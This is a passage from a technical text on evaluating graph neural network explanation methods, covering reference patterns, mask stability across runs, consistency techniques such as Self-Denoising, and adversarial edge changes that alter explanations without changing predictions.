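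*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* makes this shortcut harder. The generator makes graphs without the pattern by taking graphs with it and removing one edge from every copy of the pattern. The two classes look alike except for the missing edges, so a model can't succeed by detecting a rough trace of the pattern, though it could still use the slightly lower number of edges.

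The study also cites Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer's *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) for the related risk that a GNN exploits a spurious correlation. To reduce that risk in the molecular data, the study left out molecules whose label conflicted with the known chemical groups. The groups therefore predict the label in the remaining molecules, but a model might still not use them.

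Redundant copies cause another problem. If a molecule has two NO₂ groups and either is enough for the prediction, a mask that keeps one group is sufficient, but its AUC is lower because it leaves out the other. Luo and colleagues praised PGExplainer for finding both groups. That is useful if the goal is to find all the evidence, but not if it is to find the smallest sufficient set. A fairer test would use inputs with a single copy, or accept any complete copy as correct.

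The model may also be too weak or too shallow to use the pattern. Luo and colleagues' GNN had a test accuracy of only 87% on MUTAG, and there is no reason to expect its wrong predictions to rest on the right chemical groups. Their models have three layers, so in Tree-Grid a corner node cannot receive information from the opposite corner, which is four steps away. The model therefore cannot use the two edges at that far corner in its prediction for the explained node, even if the reference includes them. A test can avoid both problems if it covers only correct predictions and limits the reference to the computation graph.

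An evaluator can also check the reference before scoring any mask:

1. Break the pattern one edge at a time and record which deletions change the prediction.
2. Rewire the base while leaving the pattern intact, and check that the prediction stays the same.
3. Put the pattern into graphs of the other class and check that the prediction follows it.

The triangle-counting model would fail the first check, because deleting an edge from the floor of the house would not change its output. The evaluator could then score masks against the triangle instead of the house.

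### Agreement between repeated runs

A per-instance mask starts from random values, so two runs on the same graph can produce different masks. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) measured this effect by running each explainer five times and comparing the six highest-ranked edges. On Tree-Grid, the average distance between two selections was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. If the distance counts the edges that appear in only one of the two selections, then on average GNNExplainer replaced about two of its six edges between runs and PGExplainer replaced fewer than one.

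Nerini and colleagues obtained an apparently different result. On their scale, where 1 means identical masks, GNNExplainer's edge masks had a stability between 0.96 and 0.99, and GraphMask's had one between 0.80 and 0.89. They scale two masks $a$ and $b$ to length 1 and compute

$$\mathrm{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert} - \frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert} \right\rVert$$

This formula compares the masks' values and ignores how they rank the edges, so masks whose values are all similar score highly even if their rankings have nothing in common. If we draw two masks for a large graph at random, with every value between 0.45 and 0.55, their stability is about 0.96, which is higher than the 0.95 that Nerini and colleagues recommend for reports to regulators. If the values range from 0 to 1 instead, their stability is only 0.65.

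GNNExplainer's values can stay close together because, at the library defaults, a run moves each value only a limited distance from where it started. A stability of 0.96 is therefore consistent with the unstable selections on Tree-Grid and with Di Mauro and colleagues' finding that repeated runs often rank edges differently. For users who report only the top edges, comparing those edges across runs is a more relevant check.

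GraphMask either keeps or drops each edge, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues could measure agreement between training runs with kappa, which is 0 when masks agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Over five seeds, kappa was between 0.65 and 0.79. Two masks that each keep 27% of the edges, as in the question-answering model, would agree on 61% of edges by chance. For such masks, a kappa of 0.65 corresponds to 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.79 to 92%. At a kappa of 0.65, about a quarter of the edges that one mask keeps are missing from the other.

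A trained generator always gives the same mask for the same input, but training it again with a different seed can produce different masks. The amount of variation depends on the number of training instances and on the model being explained. In the point-cloud benchmark, generators for some classifiers appeared to produce good rankings in some training runs and reversed rankings in others. Users can detect this variation only by retraining the generator with another seed.

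### Making masks more consistent

In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trace the inconsistency to the loss. Several subgraphs can lead to the same output, and a loss that depends only on the output can't distinguish between them. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a term that penalizes differences between the model's internal representations of the masked graph and those of the original.

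Their main version compares representations indirectly. It groups the representations of many graphs into about 20 clusters and uses the cluster centres as anchors. If $s_v^l$ lists the distances from node $v$'s representation in layer $l$ to all the anchors, and $s_v'^{\,l}$ lists them for the masked graph, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{v} \big\lVert s_v^l - s_v'^{\,l} \big\rVert^2$$

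Suppose two anchors are at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the original representation is (2, 0), so both distances are 2. A masked graph with the representation (3, 0) has distances of 3 and 1 and a loss of 2. Another with the representation (2, 1) is just as far from the original, but its distances are both 2.24 and its loss is 0.11. The second change has a lower loss because it doesn't move the graph closer to one cluster than to the other.

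According to the 2022 version of the study, this term roughly halved the distance between GNNExplainer's selections on Tree-Grid, to 2.21, and left PGExplainer's at 0.13. Zhao and colleagues also describe a variant that treats the anchors as centres of Gaussian distributions and another that trains a network to estimate how much information two graphs share.

Alignment could also reduce hindsight bias. In the star with three red and two blue edges, keeping a single red edge preserves the answer. But if the centre's representation stores the two counts separately, it changes from (3, 2) to (1, 0), and the added term penalises this change. If the representation stores only the difference between the counts, both graphs give 1 and alignment does not help. Alignment also works less well if the representations contain a lot of information the prediction doesn't use, because the mask has to preserve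 it too.

Jointly trained masks offer a cheaper signal. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* applies such a model to its own masked graph and lowers the score of every edge that changes. For an edge with a score of $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\Big(0,\ \big(1 - \eta\,\lvert m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}\rvert\big)\,m^{(1)}\Big)$$

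At $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.85 to 0.35 gets a final score of 0.43, while an edge that falls from 0.80 to 0.78 gets 0.78. The stable edge now ranks higher, although it started lower.

This correction, called Self-Denoising, raised the AUC against the known patterns in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, for a GAT on molecules with benzene rings, and the smallest was less than 0.1. It added only 4% to 6% more computation. To choose $\eta$ without knowing the correct edges, the method retrains only the final classifier for ten epochs on the corrected masks and picks the value that gives the best validation accuracy.

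Self-Denoising relies on important edges having more stable scores than unimportant ones, but a strong size penalty can prevent this. In one model for BA-2motifs, raising the penalty weight to 1 lowered the accuracy from at least 95% to 81%, and the scores of even the pattern edges began to depend on the surrounding edges. A stable score also doesn't prove that an edge is relevant, because a model can give an irrelevant edge the same high score twice.

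A more compute-intensive alternative, Explanation Ensemble (2025), trains five models independently and treats edges on which they disagree as unreliable. This adds about 400% to the computation. Combining it with Self-Denoising worked better than the ensemble alone, so the two methods seem to detect partly different errors. Edges on which the five models agree may be good candidates for the cause of the label, but a model already in use may rely on other edges. To estimate confidence in a post-hoc mask for that model, the user has to keep the model fixed and repeat only the explanation.

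### Small changes to the graph

*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang et al., 2024) tests whether an attacker can change an explanation without changing the prediction. In the paper's example, a GNN correctly flags a social-media account as malicious because of its links to other malicious accounts. After the attacker adds links to ordinary users, the GNN still flags the account, but the explainer highlights those users, who may then come under suspicion.

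If $E_S$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked edges before the attack and $\tilde{E}_S$ those after it, the attacker tries to maximise the number of edges that drop out:

$$\max\ \big\lvert E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S \big\rvert$$

The attacker knows the explainer's loss and the edges it selected, but not their mask values or the details of how the explainer was trained. Four conditions limit the attack:

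- All edges of the original explanation stay in the graph.
- The number of added and deleted edges stays within a fixed budget.
- The distribution of node degrees remains almost the same, according to a statistical test.
- The GNN still predicts the correct label.

The first condition rules out the trivial attack of deleting the explanation. Li and colleagues prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and they use two approximations instead. One scores each possible change by its effect on the explainer's loss. The other simulates the gradient steps the explainer takes to fit its mask, and chooses changes that should lower the mask values of the original edges.

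Changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation. The same changes affected explainers that the attack did not target. In one of these, which fits a simpler surrogate model instead of a mask, changing two edges replaced 50% of the explanation.

Some of this difference could arise without an attack. On Tree-Grid, about a third of GNNExplainer's top six edges changed between ordinary runs. A fair comparison would measure the change caused by the attack against the change between two runs on the original graph, with the same dataset and number of selected edges.

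A different explanation may also be correct for the altered graph. In the bank graph, the mask kept the route from the fraudulent account D through A to T. Suppose an attacker adds one payment to C from another fraudulent account, F. C already pays T, so the route from F through C to T becomes a third route that is sufficient on its own. A new mask may keep this route and drop the one from D, so a single added edge can change the entire explanation. The model still flags T, and each mask shows a route that is sufficient for that prediction.

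Running the model on only the selected edges distinguishes this case from a misleading explanation. If those edges preserve the prediction, the attack has created or exposed a substitute for the original ones. If they don't, as we would expect for links to ordinary users, the mask has failed by its own criterion. Fitting several masks to the altered graph with different seeds would then show whether the original edges still appear in some of them.
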